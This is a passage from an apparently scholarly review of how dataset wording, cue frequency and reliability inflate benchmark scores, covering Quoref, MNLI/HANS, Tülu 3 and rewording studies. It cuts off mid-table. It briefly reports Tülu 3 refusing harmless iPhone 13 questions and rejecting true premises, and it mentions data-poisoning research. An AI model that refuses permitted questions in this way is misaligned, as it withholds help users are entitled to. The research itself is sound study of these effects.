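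The larger models mostly show the same trend. T5-large gained 7.1 points on non-pattern questions in MultiRC, 6.0 in ROPES and 5.3 in PIQA, but no more than 1.2 on pattern questions in any dataset. The main exception is Quoref, where T5-large's scores are suspect. BART-large gained 14.8 points on Quoref's non-pattern questions, but on SciQA it lost 25.3 points on pattern questions and 18.8 on the rest when it had more data. Each score averages three runs, and one failed run would produce a drop of about that size.

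ClariQ doesn't fit the explanation. Adding 1,280 questions with other wording didn't narrow the gap for either base model, and T5-base's gap stayed between 3 and 4 points. Either 1,280 questions were too few or the gap has some other cause.

The number of examples predicts the gain poorly. For T5-base, 366 extra questions in ROPES produced a larger gain than 9,663 in PIQA.

### Removing counterexamples from MNLI

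Tu and colleagues ran an experiment with the control that the first preprint lacked. They wanted to know why pretrained models did fairly well on HANS, the test where the second sentence repeats words from the first but often doesn't follow from it. They suspected that the models had learned from the few MNLI training pairs that break the word-overlap rule.

MNLI has 727 training pairs, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 of its 393,000, in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first but the second doesn't follow from it. To test their suspicion, Tu and colleagues took all the pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow and sorted them by the proportion of its words that also appear in the first. They then removed more and more of these pairs, starting with the highest overlap, and fine-tuned the models again each time.

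Accuracy on HANS fell as Tu and colleagues removed more pairs from the training data. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than a model without pretraining. RoBERTa-large, the largest model with the most pretraining text, kept its accuracy slightly longer. When they removed the same number of pairs at random, accuracy on HANS did not fall.

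The random removal shows that the models failed because they lacked a particular kind of example, not because they lacked data. The ordinary pattern, in which the two sentences share words and the second follows from the first, was as common after the removal as before. This result supports the idea that what is missing from a training set matters more than what is abundant. It also agrees with the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, in which the effect of model size depended on the majority fraction.

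The removed pairs made up 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs, which is 35 times the 727 examples sometimes credited with the whole result. Most of these pairs had only partial overlap, so models may learn from near-counterexamples as well as exact ones. If so, they depend less on a tiny group of examples than the figure of 727 suggests.

How many counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard they are to learn from. The question-pair dataset QQP contains 247 pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning, but the models still did badly on PAWS. To compare HANS and PAWS directly, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 11,990 examples from each. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with the full set. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 for HANS.

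Rare examples also take longer to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, its accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs stopped improving after about five passes through the data. On the rare pairs where at least 80% of the words overlapped but the second sentence didn't follow from the first, it kept improving until about the tenth pass. Stopping training when the average score levels off therefore leaves the model worse at rare examples than it could have been. Longer training can partly make up for low frequency, since each extra pass shows the model the rare examples again.

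The MNLI and Quoref results both show that rare kinds of example matter a great deal. But "Where" questions in Quoref aren't counterexamples, as the 727 MNLI pairs are, so a dataset creator can't use that number to decide how many such questions to collect.

### How few examples can teach a pattern

Developers now fine-tune assistants on mixtures of many datasets, so a question form that fills one small dataset may be a tiny fraction of the mixture. Murray and colleagues traced one of Tülu 3's failures to roughly 250 of its about 940,000 fine-tuning examples, or 0.03%.

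These examples come from a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back on false premises. Each of the 250 examples asks when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answer corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises in the same form. A user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, and it replied that he hadn't invented it.

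Murray and colleagues trained models on different amounts of this data and with different numbers of balancing examples, which ask about a real invention in the same form and receive a straight answer. Removing the rejections reduced the failure, and so did adding balancing examples. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises, so the balancing examples did not undo what the models were meant to learn.

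Every balancing example makes the question form "When did X invent Y" more common in the training data, yet the failure becomes rarer, which suggests that frequency itself is not the problem. The balancing examples make the pairing between this form and a rejection less consistent. Before balancing, every question in this form was paired with a rejection, so the spurious correlation had no counterexamples.

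The 250 examples were only part of the data that led the models to reject true premises. When Murray and colleagues left the rest of the 11,000 prompts out of the training mixture, the models rejected fewer true premises overall. The 250 examples supplied the question form, and thousands of others had made the model more likely to contradict people. The experiments also did not include Tülu 3's later reinforcement learning.

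Other patterns in Tülu 3 came from similarly small groups of training examples. Only 220 prompts teach the model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made it, but it sometimes says Ai2 made other companies' models too. Several examples contain refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the model refuses to answer a range of harmless questions about that phone.

Some patterns do depend on relative frequency. Murray and colleagues trained models on training sets that varied the number of two-part maths problems with and without the closing phrase "I hope it is correct". The models used the phrase more when more examples had it and less when more examples lacked it. The researchers conclude that a model learns the probability of the phrase. A developer who wants to remove such a habit must change the proportion of examples that show it, and a few counterexamples among 100,000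 would have little effect.

### Frequency and reliability varied separately

In most of these experiments, a feature's frequency and its reliability as a clue to the answer change together. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) varied them separately.

Researchers fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from three families (Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) on multiple-choice questions. In the training data, the correct option had a label such as "(Reward: 5)" next to it, and the others had "(Reward: 0)". At test time, the researchers moved the high value to a wrong option. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the models then chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained without the labels. The effect was just as strong when a nonsense word replaced "Reward".

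To vary the labels' reliability, Jia and Wu put the high value next to the correct option with probability p and next to a random wrong option otherwise. They still trained the model on the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3 followed a misleading label 5.3% of the time after training with p = 0.5 and 94.6% after training with p = 1. Both training sets had labels in every question, so the difference comes entirely from reliability. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the increase was steepest when p was between about 0.86 and 0.94.

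They then varied the share of training questions that had labels, keeping the labels perfectly reliable. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA when the label marked a wrong option.

| Share of training questions with labels (%) | Gemma 2, 9B (%) | Qwen3, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5 | 66.8 |
| 1 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| 2 | 22.6 | 43.8 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 10.4 |

A share of 1%, only 61 of 6,000 questions, was enough to do substantial damage. Without the labels, both models still answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at every share, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

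These results come from one training run per share, and the 0% rows used a larger set of test questions. A misleading label already cut Qwen3's accuracy from 88.0% to 66.8% before the model was trained on any labels. A small share of labelled questions had a weaker effect when the rest of the training data consisted of general instructions instead of CommonsenseQA questions. In that mixture, Qwen3 followed misleading labels 59.7% of the time with no labelled questions in training, 65.3% with 1% and 86.0% with 5%.

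Jia and Wu can't tell whether the number of labelled questions or their share matters, because all the CommonsenseQA mixtures were the same size. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples. In that research, a nearly constant number of these examples was enough for the attack to work, regardless of the size of the dataset. If that holds for accidental patterns too, a dataset creator can't make a misleading clue harmless by adding more examples without it.

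The words "What is the name" are not a clue of this kind, so this evidence suggests that their high share in Quoref should not by itself lead a model to learn a false rule. A real clue, such as a name's prominence in the paragraph, could do so even if it appeared in far fewer questions. Pattern share is therefore a poor measure of shortcut risk, though it partly indicates how little training a model gets on other question forms.

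### Word frequency in pretraining data

Pretraining also exposes a model to far more words and question forms than any fine-tuning set can supply. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of their effect. The researchers tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its pretraining text was public, so they could count how often each number appeared in it.

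They defined a performance gap of their own, which compares questions by the frequency of the terms in them:

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher when the first number was common in the pretraining text than when it was rarer. For addition, its accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers had appeared in the pretraining text millions of times.

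Common numbers such as 2 and 10 are also easier to multiply by, so the multiplication figure may partly reflect difficulty as well as frequency. But difficulty can't easily explain every case, such as the gap of more than 20 points between accuracy for 24 and for 23.

A frequency gap can grow while a model is learning a task and close once it has mastered it. In a harder version of the multiplication task, the model had to work out from the solved examples that "#" meant multiplication. Going from two examples to sixteen raised accuracy from 3.1% to 11.0% but widened the gap from 14.1 to 39.6 points, so the extra examples helped mostly with common numbers. On converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the model was nearly perfect with eight examples and the gap was very small.

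Razeghi and colleagues could only observe correlations in finished models. Two studies from 2026 changed the pretraining data instead.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well the words of a pretraining corpus match those of a benchmark. If Q(w) is the frequency of a word w in the benchmark and P(w) its frequency in the corpus, their measure is:

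cross-entropy = − sum over all benchmark words of Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

A lower value means a closer match. If the value is one bit lower, the benchmark's words are twice as frequent in the corpus on average (geometric mean).

Kim and colleagues first trained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on different corpora. For the largest models, the measure and accuracy ranked three corpora in the same order on all eight benchmarks compared. The corpora also differ in quality and genre, so the researchers next used only DCLM, a large collection of web text. They ranked its documents by how much each one improved the match with seven target benchmarks, and kept the top 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on the same amount of text from each selection.

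Average accuracy on the seven targets rose with each stricter selection, by about 14 points per bit. Four other benchmarks showed no such trend. They share about as much vocabulary with the targets as the targets share with one another, so one might have expected some of the gain to carry over.

This is a form of overestimation if a reader takes a higher score on the seven benchmarks as a sign of better general reasoning. It is less clear that wording causes the higher scores. Documents that use a benchmark's words also tend to cover its subjects, so the stricter selections may have taught the models relevant facts. The tests also scored each answer option by the probability the model assigned to its text, which may reward familiar words more than having the model write an answer would.

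In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, the most recent study, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how the effect of frequency changes during training. Their models answered questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears about three times as often in the pretraining text. Countries mentioned more often do tend to be larger, so choosing the one with more mentions often gives the right answer.

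Chan and colleagues trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and sentences that correctly state which of two countries is larger. At many points in training, they checked what best predicted the models' answers: how often each name had appeared so far, which name came first in the question, or which country was larger. The models first favoured the more frequent name, then the name in a particular position in the question, and only then began to choose the correct answer.

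Whether the models reached the last stage depended on how much of the training data consisted of comparison sentences. At 0% and 0.01%, the models never learned the task and settled on a position. At 0.1%, they began to learn it after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1%, within the first 1,000. The early preference for frequent names was nearly identical in all four cases, so adding task examples did not prevent this shortcut, but 0.1% or more was enough for the models to later stop relying on it.

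Chan and colleagues also changed how often each name appeared. In ordinary text, a few countries get most of the mentions. When they evened out the mentions in the ordinary text, the models' preference for frequent names was much weaker. When they also evened out the mentions in the comparison sentences, the preference almost disappeared, and the models learned the correct method earliest. Models trained on the usual uneven text kept some of the preference to the end of training, still doing better when the right answer was the more frequent name.

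To even out the mentions, the researchers had to choose different documents, which may have differed in other ways, such as covering less American politics. Those differences could explain some of the improvement. The comparison sentences were also worded exactly like the test questions, so these experiments don't show how well the models would handle the task in another form.

The same stages appeared in the OLMo 2 models, which learned from natural text without any added comparisons. Models of all four sizes favoured frequent names at first and then a position. On questions about countries' areas, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never got past these two stages. The 13-billion-parameter model began to use the correct method after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. A larger model seems to need fewer examples of a task to stop relying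 on frequency, which could help explain why pattern frequency made little difference to the large models in the first preprint. However, Chan and colleagues changed the training data only for their smallest models, so they have no direct evidence of how a different balance of names would affect a 32-billion-parameter model.

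## Whether the measured gaps show what they are taken to show

Parmar and colleagues report an average relative gap of 7.1% for base models and 2.6% for large ones after full training, and the claim that larger models are less affected rests mainly on these two averages. The averages depend on which datasets are included, and one dataset has a very small test set. Even a reliable gap might not come from wording, because the questions without the dominant pattern may be harder.

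### Recalculating the averages

The base average includes DROP, but the large average doesn't. The table below gives averages recalculated from the published scores, and Parmar and colleagues do not report most of these averages. Like theirs, each figure is the relative gap between average scores, not the average of the datasets' relative gaps.

| Datasets in the average | Full training, T5-base (%) | Full training, T5-large (%) | Pattern-only, T5-base (%) | Pattern-only, T5-large (%) |
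|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published (base includes DROP) | 7.1 | 2.6 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Six shared datasets | 9.8 | 2.6 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| Without ROPES | 7.7 | 5.2 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Without ROPES and Quoref | 3.7 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| First preprint, six shared datasets | 13.3 | 2.8 | 17.6 | 10.1 |
| First preprint, without ROPES | 9.9 | 4.8 | 16.0 | 12.5 |

Leaving out DROP makes the size effect larger with full training, because NumNet+ did slightly better on DROP's non-pattern questions and this had lowered the base average. With pattern-only training, leaving out DROP makes the size effect smaller, removing about half of the published decline from 24.5% to 8.3%.

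ROPES matters more. Excluding it shrinks the decline with full training from about 7 percentage points to 2.5 and halves the decline with pattern-only training. If Quoref is also excluded, the pattern-only averages for the two model sizes are almost the same. Most of the size effect therefore comes from these two of the six datasets.

The first preprint supports the claim better, since its average relative gap under full training still halves with model size when ROPES is excluded. On ClariQ, for example, the gap fell from 15.6% to 7.7% with size in the preprint but rose from 11.8% to 12.4% in the later version. T5's full-training scores differ by up to 5 points between the versions, for what appear to be the same experiments. The change was far larger for NumNet+, whose score on DROP's non-pattern questions after pattern-only training went from 6.3 to 31.8.

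The large models have a smaller gap in all six rows of the table, which gives some support for a size effect. But the rows share most of their data, so they are not six separate confirmations.

### Sampling error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If every answer is either right or wrong, then for a score p (as a fraction) on n questions:

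standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The ROPES test set has 42 pattern questions, and both T5 models scored close to 0.6 on them. The standard error of each score is therefore about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 42) = 0.076, or 7.6 points. F1 gives partial credit, which can make this error smaller but not larger for the same average score. The standard error on the 161 non-pattern questions is about 4 points, so the standard error of the gap between the two groups is about 8.5 points.

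With full training, the ROPES gap was 11.2 points for T5-base and −5.2 points for T5-large. Neither is clearly different from zero. The gaps differ by 16.4 points, and the standard error of that difference depends on how often the two models succeed and fail on the same questions. It is about 12 points if their errors are unrelated and about 8.5 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The difference is therefore 1.4 to 1.9 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. Averaging over three training runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run uses the same 42 questions.

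Even these figures are probably too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars of this kind are usually much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Quoref has 2,418 test questions, so its gaps are much more certain. After full training, T5-base has a gap of 13.6 points with a standard error of about 1.7, so sampling error can't explain it. It is less clear whether the gap shrinks with model size. T5-large's gap is 11.0 points, and the decline of 2.6 points is only 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors under the same two assumptions.

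With pattern-only training, the gap on Quoref falls much more, from 19.9 points to 11.0. But the 11.0 is the difference between 92.1 and 81.1, the suspicious pair of scores that T5-large has in both published tables.

In the first preprint, T5-large scored 91.9 and 81.4 on Quoref after full training, and 91.1 and 76.0 after pattern-only training. In the second version, the full-training scores barely changed, but the pattern-only scores became identical to them. Someone most likely copied the full-training scores into the wrong table, although nobody has confirmed this. The two pairs are still identical in the third version, which Parmar and colleagues posted in March 2024, more than a year after the second.

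If the preprint's pattern-only scores are more accurate, T5-large's relative gap on Quoref is 16.6% rather than 11.9%. Using the preprint's scores in the table above raises the large model's pattern-only average from 8.1% to 9.4%, or from 10.0% to 11.6% without ROPES. The base model's averages are 16.3% and 14.1%, so the average is still lower for the large model, but without ROPES the difference is only 2.5 percentage points.

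### BART

With full training, BART's average relative gap is almost the same at base size (10.5%) and large size (10.4%), though it changed on individual datasets. From base to large, the relative gap shrank on ClariQ, PIQA, Quoref and SciQA, but grew on ROPES and especially on MultiRC.

On MultiRC, BART-base scored 1.3 points higher on non-pattern questions than on pattern questions, while BART-large scored 7.6 points higher on pattern questions. The relative gap went from −4.6% to 18.3%. BART-large improved on BART-base by 13.0 points on pattern questions but only 4.1 on the others. On the same dataset, T5 gained more on non-pattern questions, 5.5 points compared with 1.9 on pattern questions.

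Without MultiRC, BART's average would have fallen from 12.1% to 9.1%, so the result again depends on one dataset. BART-large's full-training scores on SciQA are also suspect, and replacing them with its pattern-only scores raises its average to 11.7%, above the base model's.

BART's results agree with T5's on Quoref, where BART's gap narrowed from 19.3 points to 14.4 with full training. A size effect on Quoref is therefore plausible, but the results from these two model families don't establish one for benchmarks in general.

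### Harder questions or unfamiliar wording

Parmar and colleagues sorted existing questions into two groups, so the groups differ in more than wording. A question that begins "What is the name of" asks for one name. A question that begins "How" or "Why" may need a longer answer, and a longer answer has more words to get wrong under F1. The non-pattern group can also contain other wording copied from the instructions, since the search covered only the dominant pattern. In simplified form:

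gap = effect of familiar wording + difference in difficulty

One split produces one number, which can't be divided between the two terms.

A difference in difficulty could also look like an effect of model size. Suppose wording has no effect, and a small model gets 10% of the pattern questions wrong and 20% of the others only because the others are harder. A larger model that makes half as many mistakes on both groups would get 5% and 10% wrong, so the gap would shrink from 10 points to 5.

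On Quoref, whether the gap shrinks with model size depends on how it is measured. After full training, T5-base fell 13.3 points short of a perfect score on pattern questions and 26.9 points short on the others, a ratio of 2.0. T5-large fell short by 7.9 and 18.9 points, a ratio of 2.4. The larger model's gap is 2.6 points smaller, but its ratio is larger because it removed 41% of the shortfall on pattern questions and only 30% on the rest. Neither measure is the correct one, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 2.6-point decline.

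Difficulty can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also depends on the training data. T5-base's gap on Quoref was 6.3 points wider when its training set had only pattern questions, even though the test questions were the same. The remaining 13.6 points could come from difficulty, from fewer training examples of other question forms, or from both.

Separating the pattern's effect from question difficulty takes a different kind of test. Researchers can reword a question without changing its meaning or the knowledge it requires. They can also give the pattern and non-pattern questions to people, or to a model not trained on the dataset. If people find both groups equally easy, difficulty becomes a less likely explanation. If a model not trained on Quoref shows the same gap, the pattern's frequency in Quoref's training set can't be the cause. Parmar and colleagues report none of these tests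 for their two groups.

### Replacing a word from the guidelines

The closest test of this kind, *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021), predates the work on instruction bias. It studied CCPE-M, a set of conversations about films in which a trained assistant typed questions while posing as a computer program, and users answered by voice. The assistants' guidelines were 324 words long, and 20 of the words were forms of "like". The assistants used the word in 72% of their opening turns, and when they did, 58% of the users used it as a verb in their first reply.

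Hansen and Søgaard trained models to label users' sentences by the kind of preference they expressed, such as a liking for a film or for a genre. They then replaced the verb "like" in 219 places in the 1,033-sentence test set. The table gives F1 scores for BERT after training on either the original data or a version in which other phrases replaced about a fifth of the uses of "like".

| Wording in the test set | Original training data | Varied training data |
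|---|---|---|
| like (unchanged) | 79.07 | 78.73 |
| love | 78.82 | 78.87 |
| was incredibly affected by | 75.03 | 77.42 |
| have as my all time favorite movie | 74.37 | 76.93 |
| am out of this world passionate about | 73.76 | 78.24 |

The paper's headline drop of 5.3 points comes from the last of the four replacements for "like". The only plain synonym, "love", lowered the score by a quarter of a point. The other phrases are longer and odder, and "was incredibly affected by" doesn't mean the same as "like". But the replacements changed at most about a fifth of the sentences, so the overall drop of 5.3 points implies a drop of very roughly 25 points on those sentences.

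The last column is the strongest part of the study. None of the phrases added to the training data appeared in the test, yet BERT's worst loss fell from 5.3 points to 1.8, and the phrase that had lowered its score by 5.3 points now lowered it by only 0.5. Both columns used the same test sentences, so their difficulty can't explain the improvement. The narrow wording of the original training data must have caused much of the loss.

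A simpler model without pretraining got worse on one of the phrases after the repair. Hansen and Søgaard also collected 211 sentences from film discussions on Reddit, where BERT scored 65.86, about 13 points below its score on CCPE-M. The varied training data raised the Reddit score by only 1.6 points. Some of the 13-point gap may come from the guidelines, but most of it probably comes from other differences between Reddit comments and spoken interviews.

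This is good evidence that wording from annotation instructions can inflate a score. It doesn't apply directly to Quoref, because "like" is part of what a user says and helps determine the label, whereas "What is the name" only frames a question.

### Rewording current benchmarks

Recent studies test models on reworded versions of whole benchmarks that the models were not fine-tuned on. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models scored lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals, but their rankings stayed largely the same. The study treats the lower scores as a sign that models have memorised or seen test questions. More models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which would fit that explanation, but the correlation with benchmark release date was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant.

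Memorisation can't be the only cause, because Faghih and colleagues found many cases in which a model failed the original question and then answered a paraphrase correctly. The evidence of inflated scores is therefore the net loss of correct answers across many questions. The number of answers that change only measures how unstable a model is.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, counted changes in both directions. They took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and had a language model reword each question an average of 20 times. A second model removed any rewording that changed the right answer, and a third graded the responses of eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

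Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording. It answered only 38.2% of the problems correctly in every rewording, but answered 99.2% correctly in at least one version. The range is this wide partly because of the method, since a question with 20 versions gives the model 20 chances to get it wrong. Across the study, at least one rewording in the full set changed the answer for 67% of problems. A single random rewording changed the answer for only 30% of those, or about 20% of all problems.

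Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.98 between a model's original accuracy and its losses minus its gains. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that starts at 93.4% can lose 93.4 points and gain only 6.6, while a weak model can lose less and gain more.

Phi-4, the stronger model, is more robust than Mistral-7B if losses are instead counted as a share of each model's originally correct answers. Phi-4 lost 59% of its correct GSM8K answers under at least one rewording, while Mistral-7B, which started at 48.4% accuracy, lost 94%.

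The researchers also looked at whether the rewordings had simply changed the difficulty. Rewordings that kept a problem's length turned 19.6% of correct answers wrong, compared with 28.9% for those that shortened it and 34.7% for those that more than doubled it. Because shorter versions also did damage, the researchers rule out the idea that the changes come from problems getting easier. But length is a poor measure of difficulty. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did the most harm, turning 48.9% of correct answers wrong. In an example about the thickness of four books, the printed part of the reworded problem contains only questions and no measurements, so Phi-4 may have been right to reply that it had too little information.

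No people checked the rewordings or the grading. When Thakur and colleagues used other models for rewording and grading, the average share of problems on which a model lost a correct answer fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%, though the ranking of models hardly changed. Changing only the whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, so some losses under rewording have nothing to do with familiar phrases.

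### Comparing models with people

Testing people on the same questions gives a more direct check on difficulty. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm to remove SNLI items that a model could solve through biases in the data. A model's score fell from 92% on the full dataset to 62% on the remaining items. Human performance stayed high, so it is unlikely that those items were just harder.

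*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), however, found that the same algorithm keeps too many items on which human annotators disagree. Some of the model's lost points may therefore come from items with no clear right answer. Non-pattern questions could also be less clear than those that follow a sample closely, so it would be useful to check whether annotators agree on them.

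Contrast sets offer another comparison, and they exist for several of the datasets that Parmar and colleagues used. To make one, experts edit test items slightly so that the right answers change. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets for ten datasets. For the Quoref question "Who is armed with spy gadgets?", the researchers kept the question and rewrote part of the paragraph so that the phrase referred to a different character. For some of the datasets, they also answered at least 100 original items and the edited versions themselves, and nobody answered items they had written.

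| Dataset | Model, original items | Model, edited items | People, original items | People, edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | not tested | not tested |
| MC-TACO | 38.0 | 14.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

Gardner and colleagues call the human scores comparable and reject the idea that the edited items are simply harder. The ROPES results support them, since the model lost 15.2 points and people lost 3.0. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, nearly half as much as the model, so difficulty may explain a good part of the drop. But with about 100 items, that human loss has a standard error of up to 4 points, so it could be small or quite large.

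The edits deliberately preserve most of the original wording, so they test whether a model's answers change when the facts do. They can expose a shortcut such as always choosing the most prominent name, but they can't measure how much a model benefits from the phrase "What is the name". Gardner and colleagues also point out that failing a contrast set reveals a weakness, but passing one doesn't prove that a model has the skill.

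### Removing a cue and measuring the change

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a newer method to test individual cues. A language model suggested surface features of a dataset, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether a text has the feature. The researchers kept the features that were statistically linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. Another model then edited texts to remove a feature without changing their meaning, and the researchers measured how far the classifier's probability for the linked label fell. A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right label.

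The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten features in MNLI and RoBERTa on six. Neither model depended on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when it was present.

On two sets of film reviews, the method confirmed none of the 13 features it could test, although these features were strongly linked to the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words like "wonderful" express the sentiment that the task measures. The result also fits the small effect of replacing "like" with "love" in CCPE-M, since a model that understands a word can often handle a close synonym.

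Even a strong link in the data doesn't show that a model uses it. Editing the data is also an imperfect test, because an edit can't remove one feature without changing something else. The researchers often removed several features together, which overstates the effect of each.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) shows that both a high score and a large drop can be misleading. It audits a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which simple models routinely score above 0.98 F1. A classifier given only each article's subject heading scored 1.000, because real and fake articles never shared a heading.

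Verma then trained models on some subjects and tested them on others. The F1 score of the best simple model fell by 18.4 points. But F1 depends on the share of fake articles, which had also dropped, from 46% in the ordinary test to 12% in the new one. When Verma resampled to restore the original share, the loss was only 4.8 points, so most of the drop came from the different mix of real and fake articles. The two groups of Quoref questions may differ in a similar way, for instance in how many ask for a single name.

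DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, did better than the simple model in the ordinary test but worse on new subjects in all five training runs. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the simple model. This is another case of a more capable model relying more on a shortcut, though the two models differ in kind as well as size.

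Verma removed the obvious cues, including subject headings and the news agency's name (which appeared in 99% of the real articles), along with thousands of duplicates, and F1 fell by only 1.2 points. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words from the cleaned data still left a score of 0.926. The articles came from different publishers, whose house styles ran through the whole text. A rewording test can miss this kind of reliance, because a model that scores just as well after "What is the name" is replaced may still depend on other habits that the question writers shared.

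## What the gap means for reading a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an average over all the test questions, so it depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. If a model does better on "What is the name" questions than on others, and these questions are more common in Quoref than in the task Quoref is meant to measure, its score will be too high. The size of the error depends on the gap and on the pattern's share of both the test set and the intended task.

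### From the gap to the overestimation

Let p be the pattern share of the test set and q the pattern share of the mix of questions that the benchmark should represent. If a model scores a on pattern questions and b on the others, the gap is a − b, and:

reported score = p × a + (1 − p) × b = b + p × gap

corrected score = q × a + (1 − q) × b = b + q × gap

overestimation = reported score − corrected score = (p − q) × gap

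A gap of 20 points does not distort the score if p equals q, because the benchmark then has the right mix of examples with and without the pattern. A gap of only 5 points adds 4 points to the score if p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. If p is smaller than q, a positive gap makes the score too low.

The formula leaves out the pattern share of the training set because that share affects the score only by changing the gap. When q is unknown, setting it to zero gives the largest possible overestimation, p × gap. The table shows p × gap calculated from the scores that Parmar and colleagues reported for full training. A negative figure is the largest possible underestimation. The DROP figures are for NumNet+.

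| Dataset | Pattern share of test set (%) | Gap, T5-base | Largest overestimation, T5-base | Gap, T5-large | Largest overestimation, T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 89.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| DROP (NumNet+) | 62.5 | −2.9 | −1.8 | | |
| MultiRC | 41.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| PIQA | 42.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Quoref | 60.0 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 | 6.6 |
| ROPES | 20.7 | 11.2 | 2.3 | −5.2 | −1.1 |
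| SciQA | 84.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

For T5-base, the gap on ROPES is three times the gap on ClariQ, but the ROPES gap can distort the overall score less because pattern questions make up only a fifth of the ROPES test set. Quoref is the only dataset where the error could exceed 4 points. For broad patterns such as "What AUX", the true error must be well below the maximum, since many questions would take that form under any instructions.

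The correction works whether the gap comes from familiar wording or from a difference in difficulty, because a test with too many easy questions gives too high a score in either case. But it assumes that the non-pattern questions in the test set resemble those in the intended task. In Quoref, the same 21 workers wrote both the pattern and non-pattern questions, so the non-pattern questions may reflect other habits of those workers.

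If a test set has several common question forms, the same reasoning gives a sum over all of them, where s is the model's score on a form:

overestimation = sum over forms of (p − q) × s

### Quoref as a worked example

In Quoref, p is 0.60. For illustration, let q be 0.08, the share of "What is the name" questions that students wrote when they saw no samples. For T5-base:

reported score = 0.60 × 86.7 + 0.40 × 73.1 = 81.3

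corrected score = 0.08 × 86.7 + 0.92 × 73.1 = 74.2

The overestimation is 7.1 points. T5-large scores 92.1 and 81.1 on the two groups, so its reported score is 87.7 and its corrected score is 82.0. Its overestimation is therefore 5.7 points.

Both scores are too high, but T5-base's is inflated more, so the benchmark understates the benefit of the larger model. The measured gain from T5-base to T5-large is 6.4 points, while the corrected gain is 7.8. The gain is understated whenever p is larger than q and the gap shrinks with model size. The understatement is (p − q) times the reduction in the gap, which here is 0.52 × 2.6, or 1.4 points.

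If the gap between scores on pattern questions and other questions grows with model size, the benchmark overstates the gain from a larger model. On MultiRC, BART-large beat BART-base by 13.0 points on pattern questions and 4.1 points on the others. Pattern questions make up 41.5% of the test set, so the overall gain is 7.8 points. If they made up 20%, it would be 5.9 points. Changing that share can reverse the ranking of two models only if one is better on pattern questions and the other is better on the rest.

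The next table shows how the Quoref results depend on q.

| q | T5-base, corrected | T5-base, overestimation | T5-large, corrected | T5-large, overestimation | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
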